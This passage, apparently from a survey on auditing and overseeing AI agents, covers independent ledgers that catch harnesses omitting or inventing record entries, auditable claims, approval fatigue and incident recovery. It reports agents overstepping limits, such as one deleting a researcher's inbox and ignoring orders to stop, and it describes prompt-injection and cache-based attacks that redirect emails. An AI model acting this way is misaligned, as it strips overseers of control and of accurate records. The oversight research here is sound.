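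The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind their answers, and a fixed rule identified who had written each one. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 87% of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but under the rule only 69% did. That 69% still includes tool results that the harness itself recorded, and only 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. The gap between the model's labels and the rule was larger for the other two models, at 46 and 55 percentage points.

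### A second writer outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, whatever it records in its own log, so Dai and colleagues added a separate logger at both points. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply. On the environment side, the system logs each process that starts, the exit code showing whether it succeeded, and each changed file. These entries form a ledger outside the harness, with its own hash chains and a timestamp from a public service. A small program also copies the harness's own log as the harness writes it, which exposes later edits.

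Ordinary code then compares the ledger with the harness's record, one piece of text or tool call at a time, in both directions:

- If something is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness omitted it.
- If something is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or rewrote it.

The researchers discovered SWE-agent's missing tool calls through this comparison. In one run, the ledger contained four messages, starting with the refused reply and the refusal, but the record contained only the last two.

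Splitting records into comparable pieces takes 15 to 26 lines of code for each format. A format may also need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error message passed back to the model. At the law firm, the proxy would sit between the harness and the model provider, and the mail gateway already logs deliveries on the environment side.

### Results on records the checks had not seen

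The comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions in the 28 aider runs with false records. These were easy cases because the researchers knew what to look for. They then tested the comparison as an auditor would use it, on one unfamiliar record at a time, without the original. The last column counts unaltered records in which the code wrongly reported an invented or rewritten entry.

| Test | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | Total | False alarms |
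|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Rules fixed beforehand, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Same rules, the other two harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the top row makes the code look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the code flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of the 37 involved the last tool result of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model.

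The middle row is the best evidence. Dai and colleagues committed the rules and exemptions to their code repository, with a hash of the file, before the first run. The runs used GPT-5.5, and no earlier run had used a model from the same company. The code also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the code flagged every one.

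If the 84 records were independent, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. They came from repeated runs of the same fourteen tasks, so the real limit is probably higher. The bottom row also includes a correction that the researchers made after seeing the result, because the scoring script had misread one harness's database and counted only 3 of its 8 omissions.

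In tests with an attacker who knew the rules, newly written false text never got through. The attacker found one gap, which a small fix closed.

### When the operator controls both records

The comparison works only if the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy. In the 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, Dai and colleagues gave the ledger's writers separate database permissions and blocked every network route except the proxy, and no connection bypassed it.

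It also depends on an honest operator. The law firm would run both the harness and the ledger, so it could alter both to match, and the client's expert couldn't detect the change by comparing them. But the model provider may keep its own copy of each call, which the firm can't change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the checks produced the same findings from either source.

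Such copies aren't always available. The provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls for the two harnesses tested later, although all 426 matched. The researchers tested one provider and fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours, so the result doesn't show whether the copies would still exist when a lawsuit begins. The provider would also have no record of the email's delivery. The expert could ask the newspaper for that record, since its mail server may have kept the message.

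Other designs create shared evidence during the conversation. In *VCT* (2026), the model service and the user both sign Merkle roots of their conversations. In *VET Your Agent* (2025), a notary takes part in the encrypted connection to a remote service without being able to read it, then signs a commitment to the transcript. The operator can later disclose selected parts, which the expert can check against the notary's signature. The expert must trust the notary instead of relying on the provider's stored copies.

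### What the second writer can miss

A harness can pass false information to both the model and the auditor. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failing test result to a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The proxy then logged the false result as part of a genuine request. On the environment side, the test process's exit code still indicated failure, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it appeared, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. Similarly, if the law firm's harness sent an email but reported to the model that it had only saved a draft, the proxy's log would match the false report, but the mail gateway's log would show that the email had been sent.

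The ledger has gaps even when both sides work. The check for invented text doesn't cover prompts that the harness writes. It also can't verify the wording of a run's last tool result, because that result never reaches the model and only the exit code is available. If the model's output includes a claim that it checked every document, the ledger proves only that the model produced the claim.

The ledger can't record activity on a channel that nobody monitors. *HANSARD* (2026), a related design with observers at five points, numbers the entries for each channel so that a missing entry leaves a gap, but this also works only on monitored channels. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that their recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it. They suggest hardware attestation to show that the tool gateway ran unmodified code, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

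The second writer adds fairly little overhead. The proxy added about one millisecond per model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records checked against it, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the system kept each version. A more compact design would need about 1.08 times as much space as the records.

The tests covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, with one operator. They don't show how well the comparison would work for an agent that handles email for weeks and keeps its memory between sessions.

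## How is a claim about the system checked?

The client's expert can find out what happened to the press email by comparing separately written records, but that doesn't settle whether the firm was right to say that "a person approves every external email". Somebody clicked "confirm" before the email went out, so the firm could argue that its statement was true.

Zhao proposes defining what a claim about the system means before anyone opens the records. The idea comes from professional assurance work, where practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

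### Rewriting the firm's statement

A claim is auditable, in Zhao's sense, if it specifies four things. For the firm's statement, they might look like this:

| Element | The firm's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends the email, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
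| Obtainable records and their writers | the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | when to answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable" |

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague for an auditor to check against logs. Kasselman (2026), in the July text of the IETF draft on agent authorisation, recommends auditing recorded evidence against the organisation's own policy, but leaves each organisation to write that policy and set the criteria for compliance.

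The new claim is narrower than the old statement. It does not cover emails without attachments or the text of any email, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

The decision rule has three outcomes:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an email within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
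- The claim is supported if the records show that the auditor has every email within its scope, and each one complied.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Five states of evidence

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent.

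The auditor then gets the three logs. Their records of the 4 March email match, and Alvarez had approved it, so that email complied. To confirm the claim, the auditor still has to find the same match for every other delivery in March.

The server's log contains no grant for the press email of 6 March. If the log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued one, this email contradicts the claim for the whole month, even though someone clicked "confirm".

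For a third email, the agent's log doesn't identify a grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour. The auditor can't report a violation, because Alvarez may have approved the email then. The auditor marks the email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the unlisted email either. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The sender can't be determined without another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

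### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that some of these gaps rule out support altogether. The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never records an action it didn't take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't change their records.

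Now consider two possible histories of the same month:

| History | Emails sent | Agent's log | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b, both with grants | a, b | true |
| 2 | a and b, both with grants, and c without one | a, b | false |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log has the same evidence in both histories and must give the same verdict. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

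To support the claim that an agent sent no email that breaks the policy, an auditor needs independent evidence that would reveal any such email. Otherwise, the agent could send one and leave it out of its log, and the auditor would see the same records as if the claim were true.

To check a claim that an email was authorised, the auditor needs a record of the approval that is independent of the agent's log. The log could contain the same confirmation for the same email whether or not a person had approved its recipient and attachment. The independent record has to cover the arguments that the policy mentions.

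Signing the log doesn't help show that it is complete. In the second history, the agent can sign the entries for a and b and anchor them with an outside party. The signatures, the hash chain and the anchor all verify, because none of them depends on email c.

### Why one email is enough to refute the claim

Suppose the gateway lists 200 emails within the claim's scope. The auditor can support the claim only by matching all 200 to valid grants and ruling out any other email within scope that bypassed the gateway. A single email from the agent is enough to refute the claim if a complete log of grants contains none that covers that email. Under Zhao's model, the claim is then false in every history that fits the records.

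Refuting a claim also depends on the server's log being complete, though often over a shorter period. If grants stay valid for months, the log has to be complete for months, so a short expiry time makes the auditor's job easier.

A log can lose entries even when its operator is honest. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a monitor that writes each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering. In 70 runs, 65 of them with an injected fault such as a crash or a full disk, the chain contained every decision that a client received. Shaw then set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, and crashed it in five more runs. The chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification. If the firm's authorisation server lost a grant in this way, an auditor who assumed that its log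 was complete would report a violation that never happened.

The monitor can also record an "allow" for a call that never runs. In the 70 runs, it recorded 287 decisions for requests that got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit in the product's client software. A client set to refuse calls in such cases would not have run any of them. The auditor therefore still needs the gateway's log to check whether an email went out.

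### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful. Dai and colleagues made a harness add false text to its own record, and *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. Any claim that the conditions rule out is still ruled out without this assumption, since dropping it only adds histories that fit the same log. But dropping it weakens the case against the press email. The gateway shows only an account that people share, so the evidence that the agent sent the email comes partly from the agent's own log.

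Whether a log's writer counts as independent depends on who is checking the claim. At Zhao's firm, other teams run the gateway and the authorisation server, so a manager checking on the agent's team may accept those teams as independent. For a client who sues, the whole firm is the audited party, and it controls all three logs. Under the coverage condition, the client's expert could not reach "supported" from those logs alone. The expert might still believe records that hurt the firm, but would be relying on a judgement about the firm's motives, which the proofs don't cover.

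Outside records can help check a claim. In Dai and colleagues' test, for example, the model provider's copies of each call matched the second writer's ledger. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, so the newspaper's mail server could sign one for the press email. These receipts go into a log, but someone who requests all of an agent's receipts can't tell whether any are missing from the results. They can download the whole log and search it themselves, or services can send every receipt to several independent logs.

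The agent must also have no way around the gateway. If it can open a webmail site in a browser, it can send an email that appears in neither the gateway's log nor the agent's. According to an IETF draft that Shaw quotes, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record, so the auditor has to inspect the network and the agent's tools. Shaw's experiment assumes that every call reaches the monitor and that the operator is honest.

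### Other claims that organisations make

Zhao applies the method to several other common claims, including these:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | identifiers in the run's records that match the documented model, tool schemas and controls | whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged" | a comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every action must reach | whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
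| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | signatures, an anchor held by another party, and a record the agent doesn't write | events that no second record covers |

A claim about a test needs similar care. Zhao's example is a set of rules for spotting agents with more privileges than their tasks need. On 1,187 configurations from six sources, the rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules did best on one source, at 0.961, but a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000 there. The 0.961 may reflect how the test set was built, so it is poor evidence that the rules would work on a new system.

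### The measures in Auditable Agents

Zhao's method extends the Auditable Agents framework, which judges one action at a time. The two papers share authors. In the framework, Nian and colleagues require a verdict to answer five questions, and they propose two measures for each:

| Question | Is the evidence there? | How good is it, or what does it cost? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | share of relevant actions in the record | share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
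| In what context? | share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals | total length of the missing phases |
| Did it comply? | share of policies that the record can decide | time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Who was responsible? | share of actions traceable all the way back to whoever started them | average length of the chain recovered |
| Can anyone trust the record? | protection level: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed | time needed to verify it |

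The first two measures are

action coverage = relevant actions recorded ÷ relevant actions taken

record fidelity = average of (necessary fields kept ÷ necessary fields) over the recorded actions

Suppose the agent sends ten emails, and an auditor needs the time, sender, recipient and attachment hash of each. If the log lists all ten but omits the recipients, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 75%. Policy P-7 is still undecidable for all ten emails if no other record contains the recipients. Nian and colleagues prove that any policy requiring a field that no relevant record contains is undecidable, however many events the log holds.

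Coverage is hard to measure because the auditor has to know how many actions the agent took, and a log that may be incomplete can't supply that number. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, since a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that the log left the approval out. The protection scale doesn't account for missing entries either, so a signed log gets the top grade even if the agent never recorded its worst action.

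An execution counts as auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds the organisation chooses. The other three (detection time, average chain length and verification time) only describe how well the audit works. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds. Their framework covers only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires approval". They also propose an Auditability Card, on which a developer answers the five questions and explains what happens when logs are missing.

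Their evidence comes from three separate studies with their own tools:

- A scan of six open-source agent projects reported 617 security findings. These suggest that the projects would be hard to audit, but they don't measure auditability directly.
- A monitor that signs its records blocked all 48 selected attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.
- A method that hides statistical signals in generated text attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers, its accuracy was 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives.

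None of the studies took a deployed system through a complete audit.

### Responses and missing tests

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) largely agrees with the five dimensions, but relies on a certificate issued when the system decides on an action, as well as on records assembled later. For the email whose grant log the firm lost, a surviving certificate could have shown whether the action was authorized. Certificates wouldn't solve the coverage problem, because an action that bypasses the certifier has no certificate.

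Three months before Zhao's paper, Janssen (2026) reached a related conclusion in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*: a record can't establish a fact that doesn't depend on anything in the record. Suppose one agent reads confidential deal papers and another writes to a trading desk, and both actions are allowed. To find out whether the information barrier held, an auditor needs to know which data was confidential and whether the message was derived from it. P-7 avoids this difficulty because it only requires comparing recipients and hashes. Janssen plans to test the argument with three panels of experts but reports no results.

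Brandes applies Zhao's result to records of individual decisions and constructs a false record that passes every mechanical check. Brandes also distinguishes whether a record is true from whether the decision was sound. A genuine grant can show that Alvarez approved an email, but not that Alvarez understood it or was right to approve it.

The closest experiment, *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), used 64 synthetic cases with eight ways of degrading the records. Simple checks for a trace or a schema accepted insufficient evidence in 75% of cases, and a check for a ledger did so in 50%. The paper's own scorer, which examines each required property, never made this error, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%. A scorer that rejected everything would also avoid this error, so avoiding it is little evidence on its own that the scorer works well.

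Nobody has yet tested Zhao's method. Zhao proposes testing it by taking complete records that contain known violations, deleting fields or whole logs, and re-signing what remains. Researchers would then count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false contradictions, and time each check. This would test the decision rule, but not whether two auditors would turn the same public statement into the same claim.

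## What must operators do?

An auditor using Zhao's method can tell whether the law firm followed policy P-7. People at the firm still have to write that policy, look after the keys that sign grants, and answer the approval requests. If Alvarez approves every email without reading the request, the logs will show full compliance even when the settlement memo goes to the wrong person.

### Owners, changes and written rules

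Before the agent starts work, each policy, key and connected tool needs a named owner. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that an insider with privileged access could make unsafe policy changes or block rollbacks, and they list separation of duties as one defence. At the law firm, the person who edits the rule on email recipients shouldn't be able to approve the edit, and neither that person nor the approver should be able to delete log entries.

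Operators should review changes to a prompt the same way they review changes to code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) cites research in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

Permissions also loosen after launch, often because users are tired of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed either any command or a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can run any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so a configuration that passed review at launch may be much looser a few months later.

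A policy's owner must also check that something enforces it. Yan estimated that 84% to 96% of security rules in instruction files had no matching control. Yan collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, and a program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching built-in control for 16.6%. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages. When they required a control to cover the whole rule, the estimate fell to 4.4%.

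For example, Claude Code can block the command that publishes a software package, but it can't enforce "publish only when cutting a release", because it can't detect whether a release is under way. It also has no built-in control that enforces "never commit secrets", because none of its controls checks the contents of a commit.

Yan counted only controls that need no extra code, so a team may still enforce a rule without a match through its own scripts. But the file looks the same either way, so the person writing it gets no warning when a rule is only advice to the model.

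*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes one such incident. A safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

The law firm could avoid this by listing its written rules next to the controls that enforce them:

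| Written rule | Control |
|---|---|
| Never email the opposing party | the monitor's list of forbidden recipients |
| Send a file only after someone approves the recipient and the file | the mail gateway's check of the grant |
| Never save a password to memory | a scanner that the firm adds to memory writes |
| Never reveal our negotiating position | none, so a person has to read each outgoing text |

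### How often people approve without reading

That last rule works only if the person reads the prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates alone aren't evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model decides whether each action may run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

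Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Alvarez would. But the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas an email to a plausible wrong address is harder to spot. Even if careful professionals caught three times as many of the dangerous requests, most would still get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

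Attention may also fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would explain both the rise in approvals and the drop in comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

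*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore overestimate how much its users trust the agent.

Some users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

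### What the approver sees

A careful approver can still fail if the approval request omits the relevant fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

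The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
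| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the prompt in the bottom row states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, with links to the supporting log entries. The approver then decides whether sending it would break the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and it is uncertain whether organising it helped further. After adjustment, the difference between the bottom two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

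Approvers in an office would probably do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while a lawyer who sees one bad request in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert. The consequence statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitor behind it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and an approver would get no useful warning about the rest.

### Single approvals, batches and second approvers

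The firm could reduce prompts by having Alvarez approve several actions at once. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people look at plans more closely, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since a user may reject a plan because it would produce poor code. One possible reason for the closer reading, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is that plans and previews of file edits give the approver the most information, while most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

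Standing rules can also decide many cases at once, but people may not use them that way. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action separately. A second group answered only the prompts that a model passed to them. A third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, such as spending money.

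| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people with rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so they postponed most decisions. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. The last column isn't a fair comparison on its own, because people who chose "never" got no prompt. But the group with rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

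Reducing the number of approval prompts can also remove necessary ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The ranking of policies depends on assumptions about how fast people tire. Another of the paper's results doesn't involve fatigue. Attackers who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded unless the system limited the total, which stopped them every time.

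A second approver might catch what Alvarez misses. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

In practice their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check high-risk medicines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses did the required check for between about half and almost all doses, depending on the setting, and often did not do it independently. It is unclear whether the second check helps. Of three good-quality studies that an earlier review identified, one found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors or less harm, one found no link, and the third measured only adherence. The review also describes nurses relying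 on each other to notice errors, and junior nurses hesitating to question a senior.

A law firm that wants two approvers should therefore hide the first approver's answer from the second, and reserve the procedure for a few serious cases, such as settlement papers. In other cases, the gateway should automatically refuse any request that a fixed rule can rule out, so that Alvarez sees fewer requests and each one needs judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person. If requests exceed it, the operator has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

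### Keys, tokens and the Drift theft

An attacker who steals a working token can use it without anyone's approval. In 2025, attackers stole data from customers of Drift, a chat application from the sales software company Salesloft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account of the attack. Between March and June, the attackers had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored code. They downloaded files, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. The tokens let them read the customers' data without tricking a model.

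The Record reported that Google's threat intelligence group knew of at least 700 victims. Salesloft isolated Drift's systems, took them offline and changed the stolen credentials. Salesforce, whose customer databases were a main target, cut its connection to Salesloft. Salesloft said the investigation supported the conclusion that these measures had contained the incident.

Log review seems to have failed here. Salesloft could have noticed the new guest user and new workflows in its GitHub account during a regular check. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into the account, so outsiders can't tell which precaution would have stopped the attackers.

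The incident also shows why rotation and revocation are separate tasks. Rotation replaces keys on a schedule, so a token stolen unnoticed eventually stops working, while revocation cancels a token at once. Neither helps for long if the attacker can still read new tokens from storage, which is a good reason to isolate the system before issuing them.

Google advised customers to revoke and rotate the credentials of every application connected to Drift, and to search for passwords and keys that the attackers could have found. It also advised limiting how long Salesforce sessions last, so that a stolen session expires sooner. The law firm can prepare for a similar attack by keeping a list of every token its agent uses, with each token's owner, permissions, expiry date and the steps for cancelling it.

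Signing keys need extra care because auditors must be able to check the signatures on old grants, so the firm should keep each retired public key. Someone who steals a private key can sign a false grant and backdate it. Grants that the firm anchored before the theft remain good evidence, but auditors can no longer tell the others from forgeries by signature alone.

### Log review and drills

Software can help review logs, but an agent that reads them is also exposed to injection. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which attackers sent crafted requests to a system so that misleading text appeared in its monitoring data. Agents managing the system read this text and compromised their own servers. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks. At the law firm, a log could contain the subject line of an email from the opposing party, so a reviewing agent should treat the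 log as untrusted and have no power to change anything.

The firm needs to test its approvers as well as log their decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad requests to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests tracking approvals per hour and the time spent on each. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals from one person. The firm would need to plant a fair number of requests, because reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 could still be missing about 14% of bad requests overall.

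Real incidents provide further test cases. Anthropic's post on building auto mode describes three from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a production database. None involved an attacker, and Anthropic attributes all three to models taking more initiative than the user intended.

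Anthropic also collected 52 real actions of this type, which employees had refused or reviewers had flagged afterwards, and tested auto mode's classifier on them. The classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

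The check has worked in other cases. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the publication and prompted the user for instructions. The example shows how a check before each action can prevent a leak, but Anthropic chose it, so it doesn't show how reliably the check does so.

### After a bad email

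Suppose the law firm discovers that its agent has emailed the settlement memo to an address from a hostile web page, as in the case where the agent had saved that address to its memory. The firm has six jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Contain the damage by blocking the agent's account at the mail gateway.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens and any grants it hasn't used.
3. Preserve evidence by copying the logs, transcripts, memory and cache identifiers, then anchoring a hash of the copy.
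4. Reconstruct what happened, from the email back to the memory and the web page.
5. Recover by restoring a clean state.
6. Notify the client and anyone else who has to act.

The block must be outside the agent, since an agent that ignores its instructions may also ignore a request to stop, as the one in the researcher's inbox did. The person on duty needs the authority to use the block without waiting for a meeting. Claude Code has a small automatic version: if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if no user is present.

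Operators should copy evidence before starting recovery because a rollback removes part of the session history. Reconstructing a failure is hard even with that history. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases on one benchmark of multi-agent failures. They propose recording the links between inputs and outputs, which would remove much of the guesswork.

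Operators should notify affected parties without waiting for recovery to finish. Drift's customers couldn't cancel their credentials until they knew about the theft. Similarly, the firm's client may need to change its negotiating position before the other side uses the memo, and restoring the firm's systems can't undo the email.

### Recovering memory and server state

The firm has to remove every memory derived from the web page, or restore a copy of the memory from before the agent read it. Restoring the old copy is simpler but also deletes any useful information the agent has saved since. If the firm only restores the agent's files and deletes the bad conversation, the attacker's address will still be in memory for the next session. The web page is also still online, so repeating the research task could save the address again.

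The server that runs the model may also still hold cached results from the deleted conversation. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of this in 63 cases in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. In each case, an agent had to deliver a sensitive document to an approved recipient, but along the way it read text that named a different recipient. The application then rejected that part of the conversation and deleted it from the transcript, but kept the cache. The cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of the 63 cases.

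Zhang and Yang compared two versions of the next step. Both gave the model the same new text, which did not contain the attacker's address. They differed only in whether the server kept the old cache or rebuilt it from the cleaned transcript. The agent only ever sent the document to the attacker's address when the server kept the old cache.

The deleted text changed the recipient in 7 of 21 cases when it merely mentioned an address, compared with 10 of 21 when it gave an order. When the researchers replaced the attacker's address in the old cache with neutral text of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, so the deleted address very likely caused them. Warning the model to distrust rejected content didn't solve the problem, and neither did the rollback function of LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents.

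The risk applies only when an application keeps a session's cache after deleting part of the conversation. A firm that runs its own model can rebuild the cache, cut it back to before the bad text, or restore an earlier copy. All three methods worked in the tests. If a commercial provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending the full prompt again without stored state, or changing the prompt's opening so the server can't match it to old results.

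In its drills, the law firm could also place a harmless test address in a conversation, roll the conversation back, and check whether the agent still uses the address. If it does, the recovery procedure has failed. The old state may remain even if the agent doesn't use the address, because three of the seven models that Zhang and Yang tested never acted on the leftover text even though the server had kept it.

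## How well do these designs withstand attack?

The drill with a test address covers one failure the law firm already knows about. To choose between designs such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, the firm also needs to know how often each one stops attacks its designers didn't anticipate, and how much ordinary work it blocks. Published results vary widely on both, mainly because the tests differ in how hard the attacker tries and what the agent has to do.

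### What the tests measure

Most studies report some version of three rates, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, define like this:

- attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker's task succeeds ÷ all attacked runs
- utility under attack = attacked runs in which the user's task succeeds ÷ all attacked runs
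- benign utility = clean runs in which the user's task succeeds ÷ all clean runs

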